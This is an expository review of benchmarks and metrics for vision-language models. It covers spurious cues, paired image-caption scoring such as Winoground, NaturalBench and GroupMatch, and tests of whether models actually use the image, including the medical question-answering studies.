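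When AIMV2, an image encoder from 2024, was used to search the face photographs in FairFace for "person", its top images over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. The researchers repeated the search on another collection of faces, and 14 of 15 shifts across several models went in the same direction as in FairFace. Some nearly vanished, though, such as a preference for shirts that fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

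They also planted a cue to see whether the method would find it. They turned half of a set of pictures of televisions grey and asked a CLIP model for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 pictures was grey, and the method identified "black-and-white" as the strongest association. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the numbers representing the query, grey pictures returned to roughly their normal share of the results.

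Parent and colleagues also tested whether the terms they found could predict which images would rank in the top 5%. With 16 terms, the average AUROC was 0.93, and the method outperformed its rivals in most comparisons. The score shows that the terms are associated with the ranking, but relevant features also predict a high rank. For example, "bracelet" is a good reason to rank an image highly for "jewelry". A person therefore still has to decide which associations are spurious.

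### How the methods compare

| | MM-SpuBench | SpuriVerse | Causal-HalBench | SPELUNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Existing images, some of them sketches or corrupted | Real anchors, plus generated pictures | Real photographs with one generated object | Existing photographs |
| Coverage | Nine broad types of cue | 124 specific cues | Objects that often appear together | Anything a caption mentions |
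| Control | No matching picture without the cue | Separate pictures generated with and without the cue | The same photograph before and after an edit | Frequencies only |
| Models that shape the test | CLIP, GPT-4 and GPT-4V | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini | The captioning and language models |

The methods with the widest coverage give the weakest evidence about any one cue. SPELUNKA can find cues that no one had thought of, but it can't show that they cause wrong answers. Causal-HalBench comes closest to showing this, but only for cues its designers chose to edit. It makes sense to search broadly for candidates first, then test the most important ones with edited pictures.

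A model that helps to build a test can gain or lose from it, depending on its role. GPT-4V wrote the questions for MM-SpuBench and had the highest score when models answered without step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4o supplied the errors for SpuriVerse and came last on the anchors. Gemini helped to design the edits for Causal-HalBench, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest CAC. Adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for this, so it is safer to leave such a model out of the ranking.

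None of these tests shows by itself that a model used the image, because the model could answer some of the questions from their wording alone. Researchers can check for this by removing the image.

### One repair, several benchmarks

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, a repair method that its developers tested on several of these benchmarks. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove something a model has learned. The most successful version of PURGE uses cues found in much the same way as in SpurLens. It trains the model to keep answering "yes" when the object is present without the cue, and to stop answering "yes" when the cue is present without the object. In the surfboard example, it would use images of surfboards in garages and images of beaches without surfboards.

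The training minimises this quantity, averaged over the two sets of pictures:

Loss = −log P(yes | object without cue) + (2λ/β) × log(1 + [P(yes | cue without object) / P₀(yes | cue without object)]^β)

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. λ controls how strongly the model unlearns, and β controls how sharply the penalty rises. As the unwanted "yes" becomes less likely than it was originally, the second term has less and less effect on training, which limits damage to the model's other abilities.

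The table gives results before and after this training. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, is among the newest models in any of these studies. The commercial models in SpuriVerse date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench accuracy | 59.7% → 71.9% | 60.1% → 64.3% |
| Causal-HalBench, CAC | 4.5 → 1.7 | 5.1 → 3.2 |
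| Causal-HalBench, AAC | 1.8 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.6 |
| Causal-HalBench, CHR | 12.9% → 3.2% | 11.6% → 4.3% |
| POPE accuracy, random objects | 67.2% → 98.1% | 79.9% → 91.6% |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 41.2% → 11.3% | 36.2% → 20.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy on the developers' own test | 32.0% → 60.1% | 47.5% → 59.2% |

Every measure improves, including MM-SpuBench, which uses multiple-choice questions even though the training questions were yes-or-no. But the size of the improvement varies greatly. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rises by about 12 points on POPE but by only 4 on MM-SpuBench, so reporting POPE alone would make the training look much more effective.

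Even the ranking of PURGE's versions depends on the test. The version described here beats the other two on all three Causal-HalBench metrics, but it comes last on pictures that contain the cues but not the object, with hallucination rates of 20% to 23%. The version trained on photographs with the object masked out does best on those pictures, at 12% to 16%. All three hallucinate far less than the original model, whose rates are 56% to 65%.

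Some of the starting scores look too low. LLaVA-1.6-7B begins at 67.2% on POPE's easiest questions, while Xu and colleagues measured 87.1% on POPE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a slightly larger model from the same series. If the prompt or the way the developers read the answers lowered the starting score, part of the gain may come from the model learning the expected answer format. The MM-SpuBench result after training is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 71.9% and 78.3% for the same model and method. PURGE trains on COCO photographs and Causal-HalBench uses edited COCO photographs, so the improvement on Causal-HalBench may not carry over fully to pictures from other sources.

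## What do matched pairs of images and captions reveal that single questions do not?

Suppose half the pictures in a test contain a surfboard, and a model answers "yes" every time it is asked whether a picture contains one. Its accuracy is 50%. If the pictures are paired, one with a surfboard and one without, and the model gets credit only when it is right about both, its score drops to zero, because it gets one answer wrong in every pair. A model that always answers "no" also scores zero.

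Different kinds of pairs expose different shortcuts. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) uses one image and two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether it is below. A model that always says "yes" fails these pairs, but a model that ignores the image could pass some of them by guessing the more usual arrangement. That model fails when the pair has two images and one question with a different correct answer for each image, because it gives the same answer twice. Tests with two images and two texts combine both checks.

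A matched pair exposes a model's reliance on the setting only if the setting is the same in both pictures. If one picture shows a surfboard on a beach and the other shows an empty garage, a model that uses the beach to decide whether a surfboard is present gets both right.

### Winoground's three scores

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts put together 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in a set contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", so a model can't match the captions to the images by checking which objects each caption mentions.

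The model gives every combination of image and caption a score for how well they match. If s₁₂ is the score of image 1 with caption 2, and each image belongs with the caption of the same number, a set passes under these conditions:

Text score: s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁

Image score: s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂

Group score: all four of these comparisons hold

The text score measures whether the model gives each image's own caption a higher score than the other caption, and the image score measures whether it gives each caption's own image a higher score than the other image. A model that assigns scores at random passes either one a quarter of the time, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. The group score requires all four comparisons to come out right, but these are not independent. They all hold exactly when the two correct image-caption combinations have the two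 highest scores. Any of the six possible pairs of combinations is equally likely to score highest by chance, so the chance level is 1/6.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL (highest group score of any model) | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

All the models had group scores below chance. They did worst on sets whose two images came from the same photo series, usually with the same people, background and lighting. On those sets, 12 of the 19 models had a group score of zero, while human raters scored 91%. Thrush and colleagues conclude that the models were choosing the same image whatever the caption, or the same caption whatever the image.

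Some of the failures have little to do with word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled every set by the abilities it requires and found that only 171 of the 400 directly test how words combine. CLIP's image and group scores were zero on the 38 sets in which a crucial detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see. Other sets require unusual knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold.

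A low group score can also hide large differences between models. CLIP scored 8% and LXMERT, an older model, scored 4%. But when Diwan and colleagues had each model search all 800 images or captions in the dataset, CLIP put the right match in its top ten about 80% of the time, compared with 16% to 27% for LXMERT.

### NaturalBench's separate answers

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same design to models that answer questions. Its developers looked for pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and another model had matched wrongly. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. Each set has two images and two questions, which makes four combinations, and every question offers two possible answers. The benchmark reports three measures besides ordinary accuracy:

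Question accuracy = share of questions that the model answers correctly for both images

Image accuracy = share of images for which the model answers both questions correctly

Group accuracy = share of sets in which all four answers are correct

The chance level for group accuracy is 1/16, lower than for Winoground's group score, because the model has to give four separate answers instead of ranking four scores.

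The published figures also show how often a model gives the same answer to both images in a pair. The correct answer differs between the two images, so a model that gets exactly one right must have given the same answer to both. The share of questions with a repeated answer is therefore 2 × (accuracy − question accuracy), shown in the last column of this table.

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
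|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% | 84% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 25% |
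| Humans | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | about 6% |

BLIP-2 looks slightly better than guessing on ordinary accuracy but much worse than guessing on group accuracy, because it gives the same answer for both images 84% of the time. GPT-4o does this on about a third of the questions and gets both images wrong on only about 1%, so nearly all its errors come from giving the same answer twice.

However, a large drop from accuracy to group accuracy doesn't prove that a model has a fixed preference for one answer, because being right four times is harder than being right once. If o3's errors were independent, its accuracy of 86.1% would give a group accuracy of 0.861⁴, or 55.0%, almost exactly what it scored. For BLIP-2, independent errors would produce repeated answers on 49% of questions, far below the actual 84%. The preference is therefore obvious in BLIP-2 and much harder to detect in o3.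 o3 could still have one, because errors usually cluster on difficult sets, which would raise group accuracy above 55.0%.

Scoring by pairs may not change how models rank. *VisualFLIP* (2026), another benchmark with paired images, reports that every model had higher accuracy on single images than on pairs, but that both measures ranked the models in essentially the same order. In such cases, pair scores mainly show how far a model is from being dependable.

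### When the right match still fails

Here are invented scores for two pictures, one of a surfboard on a car and one of a toy car on a surfboard.

| | "A surfboard on a car" | "A car on a surfboard" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (surfboard on a car) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Image 2 (toy car on a surfboard) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The text score passes, because each image scores higher with its own caption (0.30 against 0.25, and 0.34 against 0.33). The image score fails, because the first caption scores higher with the wrong image (0.33) than with the right one (0.30). The group score therefore fails too. But if we had to give each image one caption, the scores would favour the correct assignment, which totals 0.64, over the swapped one, which totals 0.58.

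Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates models by counting such sets as failures. Their alternative, GroupMatch, compares the totals:

GroupMatch: s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

For larger sets, the correct one-to-one assignment must have a higher total than every other. With k images and k captions there are k! assignments, so the chance level is 1/k!, or 1/2 for a set of two. The chance level of the group score is (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)!, which is 1/6 for two images and 1/60 for three.

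Any set that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so switching to GroupMatch can never lower a model's result. On Winoground, the switch raised results a great deal. The last two columns rescale each result so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| | Group score | GroupMatch | Group score, adjusted for chance | GroupMatch, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | −11% | 20% |
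| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | −8% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 64% | 83% |

SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP, has a group score of 10% and a GroupMatch score of 67%, which is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. GPT-4.1 still improves by 19 points when the scores are adjusted for chance, so GroupMatch's higher chance level explains little of the model's gain.

GPT-4.1's 91.38% on Winoground doesn't show that it is better than people, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first result above human performance. They take human performance to be 85.5%, but that is a group score from raters who saw one image and one caption at a time. Human GroupMatch can't be lower than 85.5% and is probably higher.

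### Does matching give the model too much help?

GroupMatch relies on knowing that each image belongs with exactly one of the captions. A person who uploads a single photograph and asks whether a caption fits it gives the model neither that information nor a second image to compare. On this view, GroupMatch measures how the model performs with information it won't have in use.

Zhu and colleagues also tested matching without the sets, by pooling all the images and captions in a benchmark and looking for the best overall one-to-one assignment. SigLIP-B16's result fell from 67.0% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on MMVP-VLM, a similar benchmark, but stayed at 88.0% on ColorSwap, where the captions swap colours. The declines show that knowing the sets can help a lot, but they don't measure exactly how much, because the pooled task also has many more wrong candidates and still assumes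 that every image has one caption of its own.

Some Winoground sets, however, can be tested fairly only by comparison, because their captions describe both images acceptably but fit one better. For example, all ten human raters accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images in its set, although in one image the child is looking *through* the glass, so the other caption fits better. Diwan and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge could score zero on such a set if it saw each combination separately.

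GroupMatch adds up a model's separate scores and does the matching outside the model, so a high result doesn't show that the model can match a whole set when asked. In *MiSCHiEF* (2026), which uses closely matched images and captions about safety and culture, GPT-4o scored only about 57% when it had to match several images and captions at once.

### Score offsets between images

In the surfboard example, image 2 has a higher score than image 1 with both captions, perhaps because the car and the board are easier to see in image 2. An offset like this affects every comparison between images but no comparison between captions for the same image, so it can lower the image score without changing the text score.

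Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how often this happens. They split the four scores into an overall average and three other parts, shown here with the values from the example:

Image preference: r = (s₁₁ + s₁₂ − s₂₁ − s₂₂) / 4 = −0.030

Caption preference: c = (s₁₁ − s₁₂ + s₂₁ − s₂₂) / 4 = 0.010

Matching signal: h = (s₁₁ − s₁₂ − s₂₁ + s₂₂) / 4 = 0.015

A model passes the text score when the matching signal h is larger than the size of the caption preference c, and the image score when h is larger than the size of the image preference r. The group score requires both, while GroupMatch only requires h to be above zero. Here h outweighs c but not r, so the model passes the text score and GroupMatch but fails the image and group scores.

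This also explains how a model can score below chance even if it is no worse than random guessing at matching images to captions. If its preference for one image is usually larger than its matching signal, it will fail most sets even when the signal favors the correct pairings, whereas random scores have no systematic preference.

One version of CLIP failed the image score on 355 of Winoground's 400 sets. In 213 of those failures (60%), the correct assignment had the higher total and the offset between images caused the failure. This share was between 60% and 64% for all five contrastive models in the study. However, CLIP's matching signal is weak, since the correct assignment had the higher total in 64.5% of all sets, against 50% by chance.

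Anudeep and Poddar also tried to remove the offset. They treated CLIP's numbers for each image and caption as a direction in space, averaged the directions of the two captions in a set, and removed the component along that average from both images. They proved that this leaves each image's choice of caption unchanged and makes the group score equal to the original text score. CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%.

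After the correction, 88 of the 364 sets that had failed the group score passed it, or about 24%. In the other 276, at least one image scored higher with the wrong caption. The 60% figure applies to failures of the image score, so it does not mean that most group failures are only a matter of scoring.

The correction also depends on having the right pair of captions. When Anudeep and Poddar used the average of an unrelated pair, the group score fell to 7%. Using the two captions closest to each image raised it to 14.5%, but using the closest 16 lowered it to 8.75%, even though the collection they searched included the correct captions. The best correction that was the same for every set added only 0.75 points. These results support the objection that such gains need information a deployed system usually doesn't have.

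A language model seems to reduce the offset without this help. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 alone has a text score of 28.3%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 7.3%. With the language model attached, the scores rise to 46.8%, 42.5% and 30.0%. The gap between the text and image scores shrinks from 17.8 to 4.3 percentage points, and the higher text score means that LLaVA also chooses captions better.

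### Discrimination or reliability?

Even the group score doesn't show that a model can judge a caption by itself. Suppose the correct combinations in one set score 0.34 and 0.33 and the wrong ones 0.31 and 0.30, while in another set the correct ones score 0.24 and 0.23 and the wrong ones 0.21 and 0.20. Both sets pass. But a system that labels each combination "match" or "no match" needs one threshold for all sets, and none works for both of these. A threshold of 0.32 rejects every combination in the second set, and 0.22 accepts every combination in the first.

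The NaturalBench developers tested how much a flexible threshold would help by adjusting it separately for each set, so that the model gave one answer to two of the four combinations and the other answer to the remaining two. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment makes group accuracy equivalent to Winoground's group score and raises the chance level from 1/16 to 1/6. GPT-4o can evidently tell many of these images apart even when its separate answers are wrong. But the developers acknowledge that the adjustment changes the task, which was to answer one question about one image.

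A fixed threshold for accepting a match can be too strict or too lenient. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested match-or-no-match decisions on larger pools of search results. BLIP-2 rejected 77% to 87% of the matches that people had confirmed as correct, while in one pool a method based on Qwen3-VL-Embed accepted 41% to 50% of the wrong matches. The models in *MiSCHiEF* also leaned toward acceptance, and were better at confirming correct captions than at rejecting wrong ones. The same differences in response criterion make one model answer "yes" more readily than another.

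| Measure | What must be right | Chance | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMatch | The total for the correct assignment | 1/2 | The model can discriminate when the whole set is known |
| Text score | Each image's choice of caption | 1/4 | It can choose between captions for one image |
| Image score | Each caption's choice of image | 1/4 | It can choose between images for one caption |
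| Group score | Both choices | 1/6 | It can separate right from wrong combinations with a threshold chosen for that set |
| NaturalBench group accuracy | Four separate answers | 1/16 | It is reliable on each item alone, without a comparison |

GroupMatch is a reasonable measure of whether a model has picked up the difference between two images, but group accuracy is a better guide to how the model will perform when someone asks about one photograph. For image search, the image score matters most. If a picture of a toy car scores too high with every caption about cars and surfboards, it will appear above the right picture in the results, even if GroupMatch counts the set as correct.

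## Does the model use the image it is given?

In a NaturalBench pair, giving the same answer for both images is always a mistake. Researchers can run a looser version of this test on almost any benchmark. They ask each question with its real image, a blank image, and an image from another question, then compare the answers. The test needs no labels for cues or groups. But the image from another question may not require a different answer, so a repeated answer is harder to interpret.

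### Five measures from three images

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Zafar, Murali and Vashist use these measures:

Blank drop = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a blank image

Visual reliance score = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a wrong image

Image sensitivity = share of answers that change when a wrong image replaces the real one

Visual benefit rate = share of questions answered correctly with the real image but not with the wrong one

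Visual harm rate = share of questions answered correctly with the wrong image but not with the real one

"Correctly" always refers to the right answer for the real image, whichever image the model saw.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the real images. With the wrong images, it still gets 40 of those right, plus 5 that it had missed before. Its benefit rate is 20%, its harm rate is 5%, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. The 40 questions that it gets right both times count toward both accuracies and cancel out in the subtraction:

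**Visual reliance score = benefit rate − harm rate**

Image sensitivity adds the two rates instead, and also counts changes from one wrong answer to another:

**Image sensitivity = benefit rate + harm rate + rate of wrong-to-wrong changes**

The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. If a model stops making harmful changes, its reliance score rises and its sensitivity falls.

### Reinforcement learning on medical questions

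*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its final answer was right, and then tested them on medical questions about images. Training on text-only questions helped more than training on questions with images. This result prompted the medical study by Zafar and colleagues, who suspected that the models could raise their scores without making more use of the images.

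Three variants of a model with 7 billion parameters each answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The variants were the original model, one trained on text-only questions, and one trained on questions with images. PathVQA has microscope images of tissue, PMC-VQA has figures from medical papers, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD have radiology images. The blank image was plain gray, and the wrong image was a random one from the same benchmark.

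| Average over the four benchmarks | Original | Text-only training | Image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Blank drop | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Benefit rate | 26.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Harm rate | 14.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% |

Image-text training raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, while image sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct answers made the model better at exploiting text and weakened its use of images.

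The averages give limited support for this. The accuracy gain is 9 questions out of 400, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from July, reports that it isn't statistically significant. Sensitivity falls by more, 8.4 points, but the drop in the benefit rate accounts for only 3.6 of them. Another 0.7 come from fewer harmful changes and about 4.1 from fewer changes between two wrong answers, neither of which makes a model worse at using images.

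The separate benchmarks show a more varied pattern.

| Benchmark and training | Real image | Blank image | Wrong image | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA, original | 62% | 48% | 62% | 0 | 42% |
| PathVQA, text-only | 56% | 52% | 65% | −9 | 46% |
| PathVQA, image-text | 60% | 48% | 56% | 4 | 32% |
| PMC-VQA, original | 50% | 29% | 25% | 25 | 63% |
| PMC-VQA, text-only | 44% | 30% | 25% | 19 | 65% |
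| PMC-VQA, image-text | 57% | 48% | 44% | 13 | 55% |
| SLAKE, original | 60% | 53% | 43% | 17 | 45% |
| SLAKE, text-only | 62% | 46% | 44% | 18 | 47% |
| SLAKE, image-text | 55% | 45% | 49% | 6 | 43% |
| VQA-RAD, original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 9 | 43% |
| VQA-RAD, text-only | 63% | 51% | 49% | 14 | 42% |
| VQA-RAD, image-text | 63% | 44% | 46% | 17 | 29% |

PMC-VQA is the only benchmark on which image-text training raised accuracy while both reliance and sensitivity fell. It is also the best evidence for the study's conclusion. Accuracy rose 19 points with the wrong image, from 25% to 44%, but only 7 points with the real image. The questions used in image-text training also came from PMC-VQA, so the model may have learned patterns that link that benchmark's questions to their answers.

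On VQA-RAD, the two trained variants both reach 63% accuracy. With blank images, the text-only variant still reaches 51%, partly because some questions can be answered from their wording, while the image-text variant drops to 44%. However, the image-text variant rarely changes its answer when given a wrong image. Compared with the original model, it has a higher reliance score (17 against 9) and lower sensitivity (29% against 43%).

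Zafar and colleagues attribute the higher reliance score to better use of text patterns. But a rule that uses only the text gives the same answer with either image, so it can't produce a difference between them. If every changed answer on VQA-RAD was a switch between right and wrong, as it must be when there are only two answers, the two identities give the original model a benefit rate of 26% and a harm rate of 17%, and the image-text variant rates of 23% and 6%. Most of the lost sensitivity would then come from fewer harmful changes, which could explain the higher reliance score. With only 100 questions, the change in reliance could also be due to chance.

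The text-only variant has a reliance score of −9 on PathVQA, meaning it did better with wrong images than with the right ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to +5, so the data don't show that the right images hurt the model. The intervals for the other two variants on PathVQA also include zero. The original model's interval runs from −12 to +13, so that model may still rely on the images to a useful degree.

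### How often should the answer change?

Zafar and colleagues treat an image sensitivity below 50% as a sign that a model's answers don't depend on the image, and say that 60.2% of the image-text variant's answers were given without any use of the image. But the same answer can be correct for two different images. If neither of two lung scans shows fluid, a model that uses both scans correctly will answer "no" each time it is asked whether fluid is present.

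We can work out how often a perfect model would change its answer. Let p₁ be the share of questions whose right answer is the first possible answer, p₂ the share for the second, and so on. Suppose the right answer for the wrong image follows the same shares and is independent of the right answer for the real image. The chance that both are the first answer is p₁², the chance that both are the second is p₂², and the sum of these squares is the chance that they agree. The rest of the time, the answer should change:

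**Image sensitivity of a perfect model = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)**

With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. With 80% "no" it is 32%, and with four equally common answers it is 75%. According to *ExGra-Med* (2024), over half of VQA-RAD's answers are yes or no. The original model's 43% on that benchmark is therefore not far from what a perfect model might score. The image-text variant's 29% is still low, but it should be compared with about 50%, not 100%.

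The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that the question provides no clue to its answer. If the answer were always "yes" for half the questions in a test and always "no" for the other half, the shares would be balanced, but a perfect model would never change its answer. The ceiling applies only to a perfect model. A model that answers at random also changes its answer half the time on yes-or-no questions, but the reliance score distinguishes the two. It would be 50 points for the perfect model on a balanced test and about zero for the random one.

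Even a perfect model may rarely change its answer when the image is replaced, because the correct answer may rarely change. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with others, usually from the same patient, and asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, about 13 specific findings and one general one. The replacement changed the recorded answer on only 9,347 of 44,786 trials (20.9%). When given no other information about the patient, the model also changed its answer on 20.9% of trials, but often on trials where the recorded answer had stayed the same. With a slightly different prompt, its preference moved toward the new recorded answer on only 65% of the trials where that answer had changed.

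Training a model to answer differently when the image changes doesn't necessarily raise its image sensitivity. In their July follow-up, Zafar and colleagues trained a model called CORAL with an extra reward for giving different answers to two similar images that had different right answers. Compared with the original Qwen model, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3% and the harm rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, but image sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 30.2%. CORAL had the lowest sensitivity of the models in the study, which alone would suggest that it used images least, but it also had the highest accuracy and the highest reliance score. Some of its training data came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the accuracy gain may not carry over to other questions.

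### Swaps that require a new answer

A more direct test changes the image so that the right answer must change too. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took photographs from POPE that contained the object in the question and used an image generator to replace that object with an unrelated one. The right answer changed from "yes" to "no", so a perfect model would change its answer every time.

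| Model | "Yes" before the swap | "Yes" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 27% |

All six models used the image, since they said "yes" much less often once the object was removed, but they still reported it in 27% to 63% of the edited pictures. The rest of the scene was unchanged and probably still suggested the object, as a beach suggests a surfboard. Blacking out the object is a weaker test because its outline can remain recognisable. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's exact shape, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still said "yes" 94% of the time, compared with 84% when they blacked out the whole rectangle around it.

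A model can also respond to the image without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues found that removing or replacing the object reduced the margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", even when "yes" remained more likely.

### A blank image is not the same as no image

Studies use different blank images. *Beyond Accuracy* uses a gray one, while *PSF-Med* (2026), another medical study, uses white. The choice seems to matter little. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered rather than declined 72.6% of questions with a black image, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with random noise and 74.6% with gray.

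The presence of an image matters more than its content. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how adding an image changes a model's readiness to refuse a request. Across 22 settings, the effect of a blank image correlated at 0.97 with that of an ordinary photograph, and the two effects were almost the same size on average. A blank image can therefore change a model's behaviour even though it contains nothing relevant to the question.

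This affects the medical results. In the July follow-up, Zafar and colleagues added a test with no image at all.

| | Original | Text-only training | Image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy with a blank image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |

The blank drop is similar for the original model (13.0 points) and the image-text variant (12.5 points), which suggests that they rely on images about equally. With no image at all, the original loses 22.0 points and the variant only 4.0. This is consistent with training having made the variant less dependent on images. However, the original may have declined to answer some questions when it had no image, and the scoring would count those as mistakes.

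The definitions are also easy to mix up. In the follow-up, "image sensitivity" is the share of answers that stay the *same*, so the image-text variant's 39.8% becomes 60.3%, and lower is better. The follow-up reports the same wrong-image scores as *Beyond Accuracy*, but it describes the wrong image as the real one cut into patches and rearranged, rather than a different image. This matters because another patient's scan contains evidence for another answer, while scrambling a scan mostly removes evidence.

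### Visual claims with unchanged answers

Many models generate reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often describes the image. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy*, the question is whether a patient's liver is normal, and a chest X-ray replaces the abdominal scan. The image-text variant identifies the X-ray as the wrong kind of image and responds that the answer can't be determined from it. The text-only variant also identifies the mismatch, but then describes a liver of normal size and shape and gives the same answer as it did with the abdominal scan.

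To count such cases, Zafar and colleagues define a hallucinated visual reasoning rate:

Hallucinated visual reasoning rate = share of questions where the model makes a new visual claim and gives the same answer with the real and the wrong image

A claim is new if it adds something that the question didn't mention. New claims appeared in 68% to 74% of the three variants' responses. The hallucination rate was 38% for the original model, 40% after text-only training and 43% after image-text training.

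The measure's name overstates what it measures, because it never checks whether a claim is true. A model can describe a healthy liver correctly in two scans and give the same correct answer twice. The measure also adds little to image sensitivity, because knowing that a response describes the image hardly helps to predict whether its answer depends on the image. Among the image-text variant's responses with visual claims, 60.9% had unchanged answers, compared with 60.2% of all its responses. For the original model, the figures were 54.5% and 51.8%.

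In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule more carefully. They label an answer as suspect if the model gives the same answer and a very similar explanation without the image, but they call this label a proxy because nobody can directly observe whether the model used the image. They suggest that some models produce suspect answers from the text alone, while others build a false picture internally and describe it. Better-balanced questions might help with the first problem but not the second. They present this distinction as a hypothesis and haven't yet tested it by intervening inside a model.

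### Swapping sound and image separately

Swapping only the image doesn't show how much another input contributes. Ma and Lin separated the effects of image and sound with a full two-by-two design. They took two clips with the same question but different answers, tested all four combinations of image and sound, and calculated the margin between the log-probabilities of the two answers for each combination.

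Here are invented margins for the question "Is there a cello sound?" A positive number means that the model prefers "yes".

| | Cello heard | Trumpet heard |
|---|---|---|
| Cello seen | +4 | +1 |
| Trumpet seen | −1 | −4 |

The model is right when sound and image agree and wrong in both mixed cases. The effect of each input is the average change from swapping it:

Audio effect = ½ × [(4 − 1) + (−1 − (−4))] = 3

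Image effect = ½ × [(4 − (−1)) + (1 − (−4))] = 5

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

**Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|)**

Here it is 5/8, or about 0.63. It should be 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the image.

On questions about sound, the index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6. On questions about the image, it was 0.75 and 0.80, so the formula doesn't automatically give values near one half. As another check, Ma and Lin shuffled the links between questions and clips 1,000 times, and both effects then centred on zero.

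More training of the usual kind didn't help. Of four rewards meant to encourage proper use of each input, three made the image effect larger, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. Training on all four combinations did help, with the right answer always taken from whichever input the question was about. On held-out questions, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and the share of answers that followed the sound when the two inputs disagreed rose by 13.7 points. Hiding one input during training helped much less, probably because a missing image never contradicts the sound.

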